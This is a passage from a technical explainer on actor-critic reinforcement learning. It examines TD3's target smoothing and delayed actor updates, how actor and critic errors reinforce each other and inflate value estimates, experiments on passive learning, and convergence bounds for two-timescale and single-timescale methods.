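Removing the smoothing lowered TD3's score by 28% on Hopper and 12% on Walker2d, and made almost no difference on Ant. The ablation results don't include a measure of spread. In the paper's main results, the standard deviation of TD3's scores across trials was 115 on Hopper, 540 on Walker2d and 859 on HalfCheetah. If the ablation runs varied about as much, the drop on Hopper is clear, the drop on Walker2d is about twice its standard error, and the drop on HalfCheetah could easily be due to chance.

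Adding smoothing alone to DDPG lowered its score on Hopper and left it at about a fifth of TD3's score on Ant. Most of DDPG's shortfall on Ant therefore probably has a cause other than narrow errors in the next state's values. The experiment measured only returns, so it can't show whether the gains on Hopper came from fewer false peaks or from some other effect of noisy targets.

Later ablations add little evidence about smoothing. In *Estimating Reaction Barriers with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pal (2024) added TD3's smoothing and delayed updates to SAC and used the combined algorithm to find low-energy paths between two states of a model chemical system. The return was 8,651 with smoothing and 8,082 without. However, the paper's comparison of update delays lists a return of 7,994 for what appears to be the same full algorithm. That discrepancy is larger than the apparent effect of smoothing.

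In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) removed only the smoothing from an actor-critic controller for a simulated spacecraft. The critic's loss then had a much sharper peak, but they plotted the loss against the critic's weights, so the plot doesn't show whether the critic's values had sharper peaks over actions. The controller failed to stabilize the spacecraft with or without smoothing.

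In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) adapted TD3 to train humanoid robots in simulation within hours. They tested eight design choices, including batch size and the use of two critics, but target policy smoothing was not one of them.

### Narrow peaks that are real

Averaging flattens real peaks as much as false ones. Suppose the next state requires precision, as when a robot inserts a peg. Its true value is $1 - a^2$ plus a real bump at 0.6, with height 0.8 and the same narrow width as before. The actor has found the best action, which has a value of 1.44. With TD3's noise, the target includes only about 0.80 because most of the noisy actions miss the bump.

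If another action leads to a state where every choice is worth 1.1, the critic will rank that action higher, and the actor will learn to avoid the peg. The lower value would be right for a robot whose motors were that imprecise, but for a precise robot it is an error that would remain even if the critic fit its targets perfectly.

In the peg state itself, TD3's actor can still find the narrow peak because the critic keeps it at full height there. Soft DDPG's actor instead follows the gradient of the averaged values. With the same noise, it would settle at an action of about 0.03, worth 1.00, even if the precise action were available and the critic were perfectly accurate.

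## How actor and critic errors reinforce each other

A critic's error changes which actions the actor chooses, and the critic's training targets then depend on those actions. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which a poor critic rates a poor action highly and the next policy update reinforces that action.

### One turn of the loop

In an example with two states, A and B, one particular torque in A leads to B. In B, the critic has the same bump as in the one-state example, and the actor starts at 0.5, where the critic's estimate is 0.068 too high.

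1. The actor follows the critic's slope in B and moves to 0.594. The error at its action grows to 0.496.
2. The target for the torque that leads from A to B now contains the critic's value at 0.594. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target rises by 0.32, although the true value of that torque falls by 0.10 because the actor now does worse in B.
3. The critic fits the new target, which may give it a false peak in A too.
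4. The actor moves to that peak, and the targets for the states before A take in the error.

As the error spreads back in time, each step multiplies it by 0.99, so it can grow only if something adds to it. The actor adds to the error if it finds another one in state A, on top of the one passed back from B. The critic can also add to it, because it uses the same weights for all states, and raising the value of A may also raise the value of B. A walking robot returns to nearly the same posture with every stride, so an error that spreads backwards from one posture can reach that posture again.

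### How errors add up along a path

Fujimoto and colleagues derived what the critic learns when its values never quite match their targets. Write the remaining gap, the temporal-difference error, as

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_w(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})] - Q_w(s_t,a_t),$$

where $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the policy picks in the next state. Solving for the critic's value, and then replacing each later value in the same way, gives

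$$\begin{aligned} Q_w(s_t,a_t) &= r_t - \delta_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q_w(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})] \\ &= r_t - \delta_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_{t+1} - \delta_{t+1} + \gamma\,Q_w(s_{t+2},a_{t+2})\big] \\ &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i\,(r_{t+i} - \delta_{t+i})\Big]. \end{aligned}$$

The final value term vanishes if the episode ends or the critic's values stay bounded. The discounted rewards add up to the true action value, so the critic error is the negative of the discounted sum of the temporal-difference errors.

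With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that is 0.05 above its target at every step overestimates value by $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$. If gaps of the same size had independent random signs, their discounted sum along a path would typically be only about 0.35. The actor makes consistently positive gaps more likely because it favours actions whose values the critic overestimates.

After the first action, the sum runs over actions the current policy would choose. The training loss covers only recorded actions, so it can be close to zero even when the gaps that determine the critic error are large.

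### A simple model of the bias

Suppose the actor's maximization adds the same bias $g$ to the next action's value at every backup, meaning every time the critic trains one value on the next. If the critic is too high by $b$ at the recorded actions, its targets are too high by $\gamma(b+g)$. Training settles when the two agree:

$$b = \gamma(b+g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{\gamma g}{1-\gamma}.$$

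With $g = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias is 4.95, or 99 times what a single backup adds. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 reduces it to 0.45. In the first case, the error at the action the actor chooses is $b + g = 5$, which matches the sum above.

In this model, the bias grows large but levels off. Values diverge only if the actor's gain $g$ grows with the bias $b$, which is plausible because a network with larger outputs often also has larger differences between actions. If $g = g_0 + kb$, the bias converges only when $\gamma(1+k) < 1$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $k$ must stay below about 0.0101, so even a very weak dependence would be enough for divergence.

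### Fixed and learning policies on Hopper

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the actor's role in this on Hopper. They updated the target networks at three rates, $\tau = 0.01$, $\tau = 0.1$, and $\tau = 1$, the last of which is equivalent to having no target networks. With a fixed policy, removing the target networks made the critic's values more volatile, but they converged similarly at all three rates. When the policy kept learning from the critic, fast-updating target networks made the values diverge.

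The runs with a fixed policy and those with a changing policy both used a neural network, bootstrapping and, at $\tau = 1$, targets that moved with every update. On Hopper, these led to divergence only when the policy was also changing, which is why Fujimoto and colleagues proposed updating the actor less often than the critic.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of the actor exploiting the critic's errors, because a learning policy's actions also drift away from those in the replay buffer. The targets then rely on value estimates that the data don't constrain. A fixed policy that collects its own data has much less of this mismatch. A closer control would compute the targets with a policy that changes just as fast but isn't trained against this critic, such as a series of actors saved from a separate run.

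### What new data can correct

In the simple model, executing overrated actions produces corrective feedback that shrinks $g$, but the accumulated bias takes longer to disappear. Even if $g$ dropped to zero at once, $b$ would fall by only 1% each time the critic refitted all its targets, so halving it would take about 69 rounds.

Kumar and colleagues constructed a case where executing the actions does little to correct the critic's errors. Seven states form a binary tree, every episode starts at the root, and only the last step, at a leaf, earns a reward. Only the targets at the leaves are therefore independent of the critic. But the policy visits each leaf less often than the root, so training corrects the leaves slowly and meanwhile copies their errors to the states above. Because the states share weights, a wrong update near the root can also make a correct value elsewhere wrong.

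Kumar and colleagues proved that in a family of such problems with $2^H$ states, Q-learning on its own data needs at least on the order of $\gamma^{-H}$ rounds of fitting. This bound grows exponentially with the depth $H$, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it doubles only every 69 levels, so it has little bearing on ordinary settings. Their measurements are more informative. In a small simulated problem with bootstrapped targets, the error grew for long stretches of training in the states that the policy visited most, whereas in a one-step problem with true rewards as targets, the error shrank where the policy went. They gave the bootstrapped learner every possible transition, so missing data can't explain the difference.

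New data can also lead the critic to overvalue the policy's poor actions if a person steps in to correct them. In the real-robot experiments of *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, when a person's correction leads to success, bootstrapping carries the reward back to the robot's poor actions just before the intervention. On an insertion task, the baseline's target values rose rapidly during training, which the paper attributes to this effect.

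### Many updates for each new step

Whether new data corrects errors as fast as the actor and critic reinforce them depends partly on how many updates the networks make per new transition, which in DDPG is one. More updates let the networks learn more from scarce data, but they also let the actor and critic influence each other for longer before new data arrives.

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) report an extreme version in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then trained SAC for up to 100,000 updates without new data. The critic's values grew enormously, even at the recorded actions, although SAC used the lower of two critics' estimates. When normal training resumed, the agents with more of these early updates took longer to start learning, and some first had to unlearn the inflated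 values.

To test whether unfamiliar actions caused the divergence, Hussing and colleagues repeated the experiment with an extra term that kept the actor close to the actions in the buffer. The values still diverged, but much less. Hussing and colleagues suspect that overrated actions start the divergence and that the Adam optimizer, which carries momentum from earlier gradients, then keeps it going.

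The values also diverged outside this artificial setting, in ordinary training of a simulated running humanoid with 32 updates per step. This happened at different times in different runs, and not only at the start. Data kept arriving throughout, so new data can evidently fail to correct the critic's errors.

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured the critic's error at the actions the actor prefers. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and set aside 5% of the transitions for validation. Periodically, they restored the simulator to the states in this set, executed the current policy's action in each, and computed the critic's loss on the resulting transition. The loss was higher on the validation transitions than on the training data, and higher still on the policy's own actions, where it measures the gaps $\delta$ that the training loss misses. Overestimation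 increased as they raised the number of updates per step from 1 to 8 to 16. New data lowered the values, but the effects of severe early overestimation faded slowly.

MAD-TD supplies the missing transitions from a learned model of the environment. In 5% of each batch, the algorithm keeps the recorded state but replaces the recorded action with the current actor's action, and the model predicts the reward and next state. This closed the gap between the loss on the policy's actions and the validation loss, and eliminated the early overestimation. On the dog tasks, returns no longer fell when the number of updates per step increased.

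When Voelcker and colleagues had the model simulate random actions instead, the returns dropped to about the level without model data. The extra transitions therefore have to cover the actor's actions to help. But this doesn't prove that the actor selects for errors. With many joints, a random action is almost never close to the actor's, so simulating it would provide little information about the values in the targets even if the actor had arrived at its action by chance.

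### Learning from another agent's data

Experiments with passive learners remove the correction an agent gets from collecting its own data, but leave the rest of training the same. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent learned from its own play, as usual. The passive agent started from different random weights and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never collected data. Both used Double DQN, a version of DQN that picks the next action with one network and scores it with another. Like DQN, it has no actor network.

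The passive agent usually did much worse than the active agent, although both learned from the same data. The two networks tended to agree more about the actions the active agent took than about other actions, and on average their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states. The active agent tries the actions it overrates, so the results enter the data, but neither agent tries an action that only the passive agent overrates.

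A fixed dataset removes the correction for the same reason, so in the simple model $g$ never shrinks, however well the critic fits the recorded transitions. (Offline methods often compensate by penalizing the critic's values at the policy's actions.)

Ostrovski and colleagues also isolated the effect of bootstrapping. In about 12 of 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. They computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's networks, so that the passive agent's errors could no longer feed back into its own targets. Its values were no longer higher than the active network's, but its scores improved only slightly.

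In a further test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original's policy and trained the copy on the data the original kept collecting. The copy's scores collapsed in all but the easiest games. They collapsed just as badly when the copy learned from measured returns instead of bootstrapped targets. An agent can therefore lose most of its performance by picking overrated actions, even when the errors don't feed back into its targets. That feedback mainly explains why the values inflate.

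The gap between the two agents narrowed substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own experience, and it disappeared at 50%. More updates on the active agent's data made the passive agent worse, which rules out too little training as the cause of the gap.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found a similar result with a very different algorithm. DreamerV3 trains an actor and a critic entirely on trajectories that a learned model of the environment generates, so its actor can exploit errors in the model as well as in the critic. Across 31 tasks, agents that learned from another agent's data generally did worse than the agent that had collected it. Adding 10% self-generated data restored their performance.

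An adaptive version collected new data only when the model's loss on the current policy's trajectories exceeded 1.35 times its loss on stored ones. It needed 5.67% new data on average, not counting the evaluation episodes the rule requires. Chen and colleagues also gave some passive agents the active agent's model at every training step. This almost closed the gap between passive and active agents on a hopping task, but the gap remained large on a four-legged robot, so model errors were not the only cause.

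### Divergence without an exploiting actor

Bootstrapping with shared weights can diverge on its own, as in Baird's counterexample. Suppose an update that raises the critic's value at a recorded action by 1 also raises its value at the policy's next action by $\kappa$. The target then rises by $\gamma\kappa$, so the gap between the critic and its target shrinks if $\gamma\kappa$ is below 1 and grows with every update if it is above 1.

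*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) discusses a two-state example with no actions. The first state leads to the second, and every reward is zero. A single weight $w$ gives the first state the value $w$ and the second the value $2w$. Here $\kappa$ is 2. If training updates only the first state, $w$ grows without limit whenever $\gamma$ is above one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the target is always 1.98 times the first state's current value.

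Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* that this happens in offline training, and they call it self-excitation. They extended the condition on $\kappa$ to a whole dataset, using the similarity between the network's gradients at different inputs. In one run with plain gradient descent, they fitted their formula to the values from steps 450 to 500 and correctly predicted a collapse at step 605. By then the policy's actions had settled at the edge of the allowed range, but the values had kept growing.

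However, the strength of self-excitation depends on which action the actor settled on. In a small network that Yue and colleagues examined, changing the output at one point changed it about 4.5 times as much at a distant point. Actions at the edge of the range are likely to have a large $\kappa$ for this reason, and the critic tends to give them high values, which draws the actor there. Exploitation may therefore have put the actor where self-excitation is strongest, even though self-excitation then needs no further exploitation to continue. Yue and colleagues found that training the actor to imitate the data lowered their measure of divergence.

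Similar feedback occurs in methods without a separate actor. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a loop in which a reward raises an action's value in one state, shared weights raise the same action's value in the next state, and the maximum in the target then selects that action again. Replaying a single transition inflates the values only up to a finite limit, which depends on the reward and the discount factor. For example, the limit would be 100 with $\kappa = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 1.

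van Hasselt and colleagues ran hundreds of DQN variants on each of 57 Atari games and counted the runs in which some value exceeded 100 in size, which no true value could do. This happened in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning. When an older copy of the network picked the next action but the current network still scored it, the figure was 33%. Picking and scoring with the same network therefore accounts for a good part of the instability. It may account for more than the difference suggests, because the older copy shares many of the current network's errors. No run diverged without bound, and values that had passed a million typically came back below 100.

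Changing the critic's architecture can stop the divergence even while the actor keeps maximizing the critic's estimates. Yue and colleagues trained SAC online on Hopper and Walker without slow target networks, a setup similar to the one that diverged in the 2018 test, and scores stayed near zero. When they added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the critic, SAC did as well as it normally does with target networks. Hussing and colleagues scaled the critic's last hidden layer to unit length and eliminated the divergence in their 100,000-update experiment. So a learning actor and fast-moving targets don't necessarily make values diverge, and how the network generalizes matters as much.

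Normalization limits how large the critic's value estimates can grow, but the critic can still rank actions wrongly. With Hussing and colleagues' normalized critic, performance still dropped slightly when updates per step rose from 8 to 32, and periodically resetting only the actor recovered a meaningful part of that drop. This recovery could mean that the actor had been stuck on a false peak in the critic's estimates, but it could also mean that the actor had stopped exploring or had lost some of its ability to learn.

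## Updating the actor more slowly than the critic

Fujimoto and colleagues slowed the actor's updates because the critic's values on Hopper diverged only when the actor was learning. TD3 trains its two critics at every time step but updates its actor and target networks only at every second step.

An actor update changes the next actions in the critic's targets, so the critic needs some gradient steps to fit the new targets. If the actor updates again before then, it follows values that the critic has only partly fitted. Delaying the actor's update reduces the remaining error and makes the values less noisy. In principle, a longer delay would reduce the error further. Fujimoto and colleagues chose two critic updates per actor update because TD3 trains its critics only once per time step, and they expected an actor with too few updates to learn badly.

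The delay also slows the target networks. With $\tau = 0.005$, a target network needs 138 steps to close half the gap to a fixed critic if it updates at every step, and 277 if it updates at every second step. Slower target networks were enough to prevent divergence in the Hopper test, so they may account for part of the delay's benefit. The program also collects two new transitions between actor updates instead of one, which allows slightly more time for new data to correct the critic.

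Another way to slow the actor is to lower its learning rate. Lillicrap and colleagues ran DDPG without a delay, but with an actor learning rate one tenth of the critic's. TD3 uses 0.001 for both. With the Adam optimizer, the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move in one update, so by that measure TD3's actor moves faster relative to its critic than the original DDPG's did, even with the delay.

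### Returns with and without the delay

The 2018 ablation that tested target smoothing also removed the delay from TD3 and added it alone to the retuned DDPG.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

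Removing the delay lowered the score by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, and slightly raised it on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. If the runs without the delay varied as much as TD3's did in the paper's main results, the drop on Ant is about one standard error, and chance could easily explain the two gains. The drop on Hopper would be far too large for chance.

But the runs on Hopper may have varied much more without the delay. Removing the smoothing instead gave almost the same score there, 2,393, although the two components do different things. This may be because a few runs failed in each case. Seven runs at TD3's usual level and three at around 300 would average about 2,400, and the drop would then be only about two standard errors. We can't tell from the paper's averages whether this happened or every run dropped moderately.

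Adding the delay alone to DDPG raised its scores on Hopper and Ant but left both far below TD3's. On HalfCheetah, the score fell by about 800. The delay doesn't replace the second critic, which by itself raised the retuned DDPG's score on Ant from 564 to 3,819.

Pal, who combined SAC with parts of TD3, tested a wider range of delays. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the returns over the last 100 training steps.

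| Critic updates per actor update | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,826 | 984 |
| 2 | 7,738 | 234 |
| 4 | 7,741 | 220 |
| 8 | 7,994 | 206 |
| 16 | 7,677 | 204 |
| 32 | 5,783 | 142 |

Most of the gain came from increasing the delay from none to 2. A delay of 8 had the highest return and made early training steadier. Pal writes that performance suffered at 16 and that the agent failed to learn at 32, but in the table the return at 16 is only 4% below the best, and the return at 32 is still higher than with no delay. The differences between delays of 2 and 16 are also smaller than the discrepancy of about 650 in the paper's returns for the full algorithm.

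Pal's delay slows the target critics as well as the actor, as TD3's does. At a delay of 32, with the same $\tau$ of 0.005, the target critics take about 4,400 critic updates to close half the gap to a fixed critic. In the pseudocode, the weight on SAC's reward for randomness also updates on the delayed schedule. The poor result at 32 could come from the slow actor, the slow targets or the slow adjustment of randomness. In TD3, updating the actor every second step and the target networks every step would separate the effect of the slow actor from that of the slow targets, but neither study included this test.

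### How far a critic lags behind a moving target

A critic with a single number $w$ shows why the two speeds matter. Let $m$ be the value that the critic would reach if the actor stopped changing. Each critic update moves $w$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards $m$, and then the actor's change moves $m$ by an amount $v$. The lag $\ell = m - w$ therefore changes according to

$$\ell_{\text{next}} = (1-\beta)\,\ell + v,$$

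and it settles where the two sides are equal, at

$$\ell = \frac{v}{\beta}.$$

The lag is the target's speed $v$ divided by the critic's rate $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $v = 0.01$, the lag is 0.1. It stays at 0.1 however long training continues, unless the actor slows down or the critic speeds up.

A faster critic also fluctuates more, because its targets are noisy. If each target contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, a critic with $\beta = 0.1$ fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.01 lowers this to 0.07 but makes the lag ten times as large. For both errors to vanish, the critic's steps must shrink, and the actor's steps must shrink faster.

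Classic convergence proofs require exactly this. Write $\alpha_t$ for the actor's step size at update $t$ and $\beta_t$ for the critic's. Konda and Tsitsiklis, who published early convergence proofs for actor-critic methods, work with conditions of the form

$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \sum_t \beta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty, \quad \sum_t \beta_t^2 < \infty, \qquad \frac{\alpha_t}{\beta_t} \to 0.$$

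Because the steps sum to infinity, the parameters can travel any distance from a poor starting point. Their squares have a finite sum, so the accumulated noise stays limited and eventually dies out. The condition on the ratio removes the critic's lag behind the actor, so the critic behaves as if the actor were fixed, and the actor behaves as if the critic had already converged. For example, $\alpha_t = 1/(1+t)$ and $\beta_t = 1/(1+t)^{0.6}$ satisfy all the conditions, and after a million updates the actor's step is about 0.4% of the critic's.

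The lag formula also helps show what TD3's delay does. In the example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $v = 0.01$, the lag just before each actor update is 0.090 with no delay and 0.043 with a delay of two. Halving the actor's step size instead has almost the same effect, giving a lag of 0.045.

However, TD3 also delays updates to the target networks from which its critics learn. Suppose a single state repeats forever and the critic fits its current targets almost immediately. Each target-network update then closes only a fraction $\tau(1-\gamma)$ of the gap to the correct long-run value, which is 0.00005 with $\tau = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The delay halves the actor's speed, but it also halves how often this small correction happens, so the lag in the long-run value is the same as before. The delay does improve the critic's fit to its current targets, which is the error that Fujimoto and colleagues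 set out to reduce. The remaining lag is harmless in a single repeating state, but with many states it can mislead the actor.

### What the separation costs in samples

The classic proofs show that the algorithm eventually converges but don't bound how long it takes. In *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave what they believe was the first such bound for an algorithm with separated step sizes. The bound is on sample complexity, the number of environment steps the algorithm needs to reach a given accuracy $\epsilon$.

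The algorithm learns from one continuous run of a task that never ends, and it updates the actor and the critic once per step. The objective is to maximize the average reward per step. The policy samples actions from a finite set. The critic estimates the value of each state, not of each action, as a weighted sum of fixed features, and each state's feature vector has norm at most 1. The proof relies on the following assumptions.

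- For every policy, the critic's average update pulls its weights towards a single solution, with a strength of at least some $\lambda > 0$. Formally, the matrix that describes this update is negative definite, with eigenvalues no higher than $-\lambda$.
- Under every policy, the distribution of states approaches its long-run form at a geometric rate, with the same constants for all policies.
- The gradient of the log-probability of each action has bounded length. Both this gradient and the probability itself change at a limited rate as the policy's parameters change.

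The algorithm also moves the critic's weights back into a fixed ball whenever they leave it. For every policy, the critic's best possible approximation error is at most $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$.

With $\alpha_t$ proportional to $(1+t)^{-\sigma}$ and $\beta_t$ to $(1+t)^{-\nu}$, where $0 < \nu < \sigma < 1$, the smallest expected squared policy gradient in the first $t$ updates is of order

$$\epsilon_{\text{app}} + t^{-(1-\sigma)} + t^{-\nu}\log t + t^{-2(\sigma-\nu)}.$$

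The second term is large if the actor's steps shrink too fast, since the actor then progresses too slowly. The third comes from noise in the critic. The last is the square of the lag, which shrinks with the ratio of the step sizes, as $t^{-(\sigma-\nu)}$. Setting $\sigma = 3/5$ and $\nu = 2/5$ makes all three terms shrink as $t^{-2/5}$, apart from the logarithm. The squared gradient therefore comes within $\epsilon$ of a floor set by $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ after about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ steps, so reducing $\epsilon$ tenfold takes about 316 times as many steps.

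The step sizes that give this rate don't satisfy the classic conditions, because the squares of the critic's step sizes shrink only as $t^{-0.8}$ and so have an infinite sum. The bound on the number of steps and the older guarantee of eventual convergence therefore apply to different step-size schedules.

Waiting for the critic to converge before every actor update takes even more steps. Wu and colleagues compare their result with earlier analyses of nested loops, in which the critic starts afresh for each new policy. Those analyses give bounds of order $\epsilon^{-4}$, so a tenfold reduction in $\epsilon$ takes 10,000 times as many steps. Restarting the critic discards an estimate that was nearly right for the previous policy. TD3 keeps its critics between actor updates, so a long delay would not waste data in quite this way.

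A bound on an average still allows some runs to go badly. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, bound the probability that the actor's parameters ever leave a region around the optimum after some time $n_0$. Part of the region's size shrinks only as $n_0^{-1/4}$, so halving that part means waiting 16 times as long. Their proof assumes that the expected return is strongly concave in the actor's parameters, meaning that it has a single peak with no flat stretches around it, which is unrealistic for a neural-network actor. In their experiments, the distance to the optimum fell steadily in three simple tasks, but they estimated the optimum by averaging long runs of the same algorithm, so the results show that runs approach similar parameters without showing that those parameters give the best policy.

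### Convergence without separate timescales

The actor does not have to become infinitely slow compared with the critic. Its speed depends on both the step size and the policy gradient, which shrinks to zero as the policy approaches a stationary point.

Let $g$ be the size of the true policy gradient and $z$ the size of the critic's lag. Suppose a lag of $z$ puts an error of at most $z$ into the actor's gradient. The actor then moves by at most $\alpha(g+z)$ per update. If the critic's target moves at most $K$ times as far as the actor does, the lag formula gives

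$$z \le k\,(g+z), \quad \text{so} \quad z \le \frac{k}{1-k}\,g, \qquad \text{where } k = \frac{K\alpha}{\beta} < 1.$$

With $k = 0.1$, the lag is at most a ninth the size of the true gradient, so the actor's update still points uphill, and the lag shrinks to zero as the gradient does. With $k = 0.5$, the bound allows an error as large as the gradient itself, so the update is no longer guaranteed to point uphill. The ratio of step sizes can therefore be constant, but it has to stay below a threshold.

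Chen and Zhao (2022), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, proved a result of this kind for the algorithm that Wu and colleagues studied. For a run of planned length $T$, the critic's step size is $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the actor's is $c/\sqrt{T}$, with $c$ below a threshold that depends on the problem. Averaged over the run, the squared policy gradient, the critic's squared error and the squared error in the estimated average reward then all fall at the rate $\log^2 T/\sqrt{T}$, down to a floor set by $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$. Bringing these averages within $\epsilon$ of the floor takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

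They make the same assumptions as Wu and colleagues, and also assume that the gradient of the policy's long-run distribution over states changes at a limited rate as the policy's parameters change. The simple argument above leaves out noise in the actor's updates, which doesn't shrink with the gradient. The extra assumption makes the critic's target a smooth function of the policy, so random steps in opposite directions mostly cancel in their effect on the target.

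Chen and Zhao conclude that separating the timescales slows the actor artificially. A comparison of two upper bounds can't prove that, because a better proof might lower the $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ bound, but it does show that a fast guarantee doesn't require a vanishing ratio.

A policy can have a small gradient and still perform poorly. But if the policy stores a separate preference for every action in every state, the starting distribution covers every state, and the probability of the best action never approaches zero, then the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return is at most a constant times the length of the gradient. Guaranteeing a gap of at most $\epsilon$ through this bound requires a squared gradient of about $\epsilon^2$, so a rate of $\epsilon^{-2}$ for the squared gradient becomes $\epsilon^{-4}$ for the gap.

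Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, reduced this to $\epsilon^{-2}$, which matches a known lower bound for any algorithm. The actor's and critic's step sizes both shrink as $k^{-1/2}$, where $k$ counts updates. The researchers found that noise in the critic was the bottleneck, while the actor's updates already had low enough variance. They reduced the critic's noise with a form of momentum that evaluates each sample with both the current and the previous networks, to correct for older averages being out of date. They also added a replay buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all the samples so far.

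The momentum needs the buffer because each new policy visits different states. Samples from many recent policies make the critic's data change slowly even though the policy doesn't slow down. The buffer grows throughout training, although Kumar and colleagues expect a moderate fixed size to work in practice. The result applies only to finite numbers of states and actions, with a separate critic value for each state-action pair. It also assumes that the critic's average update always moves towards the correct values, and that the actor can draw states from the distribution its current policy would visit.

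Most of these analyses assume that every policy the algorithm might produce explores well enough. Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, point out that this is circular, since the algorithm generates the policies. They assume only that some policy exists under which every state can eventually lead to every other. They collect all the data with a second, fixed policy that tries every action with some minimum probability. If the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and action, and the ratio of step sizes is constant and below a threshold, the last policy's action values come within $\epsilon$ of the optimal ones on average after about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples.

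The constants in that bound are enormous. In the better of its two versions, the number of samples grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-14}$, which is $10^{28}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$, before accounting for the number of states or actions. Hamza and Chen think this dependence can probably be improved. At present the bound describes how the error shrinks but can't be used to choose step sizes or a training budget.

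### A faster actor and a slower critic

In *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022), Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin reversed the usual speeds by updating the actor faster than the critic. With a slow actor, the critic evaluates each policy almost completely before the policy changes, which approximates policy iteration. A fast actor makes the policy nearly optimal for the critic's current values before those values change. This approximates value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the best action. They proved that this "critic-actor" algorithm converges when it stores a separate value for every state. In their experiments, including some with neural networks, it performed about as well as actor-critic.

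Actor-critic methods can converge without a slow actor. But when the critic has errors, a fast actor brings back the overestimation seen in Q-learning. Exact value iteration avoids this overestimation because its values contain no noise.

Panda and Bhatnagar extended the reversed algorithm to linear critics in *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (2024). The sample complexity was of order $\epsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is positive and depends on how far apart the two step-size schedules are. Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, reduced it to $\epsilon^{-2}$, apart from logarithms, with the schedules

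$$\alpha_n = \frac{c_a\sqrt{\ln(n+1)}}{(1+n)^{\nu}}, \qquad \beta_n = \frac{c_b}{(1+n)^{\nu}}, \qquad \nu = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

They argue that this is better than reaching the same rate with a single timescale, because single-timescale methods have no guarantee of almost-sure stability. Such a guarantee would mean that, with probability 1, the parameters settle down in an endless run. Chen and Zhao's bound is weaker because it covers averages over a run whose length the user fixes in advance. Hamza and Chen bound the error of the last policy, and this error goes to zero if the steps shrink suitably, but their bound is on the average over runs, so it doesn't establish that each run settles.

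The objection is that a proof is missing, not that anyone has observed a failure. Kumar and colleagues also cite a 2009 analysis in which Di Castro and Meir showed that learning with a single timescale eventually converges, though only to a neighbourhood of an optimal value.

The step sizes are also a problem. Panda and Bhatnagar state that the classic conditions hold for $\nu$ above 0.5, but their $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate uses exactly 0.5, where the squared steps sum to infinity. With $\nu = 0.51$, the exponent would be about 2.04 instead of 2, similar to that of their earlier algorithm. Their two timescales are also barely separate in a run of any practical length. If $c_a = c_b$, the critic's step is 27% of the actor's after a million updates and 22% after a billion.

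Their experiments are also inconclusive. With neural networks, the new schedules earned the best average reward on all three tasks, but on two of them the difference was too small to show much. In Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing up to a target height, and each step without success gives a reward of −1. The new schedules averaged −0.998 per step and the single-timescale method −1.000, so neither learned much. On Swimmer, they scored −0.002 and −0.018, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score (about 0.019).

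### What carries over to neural-network critics

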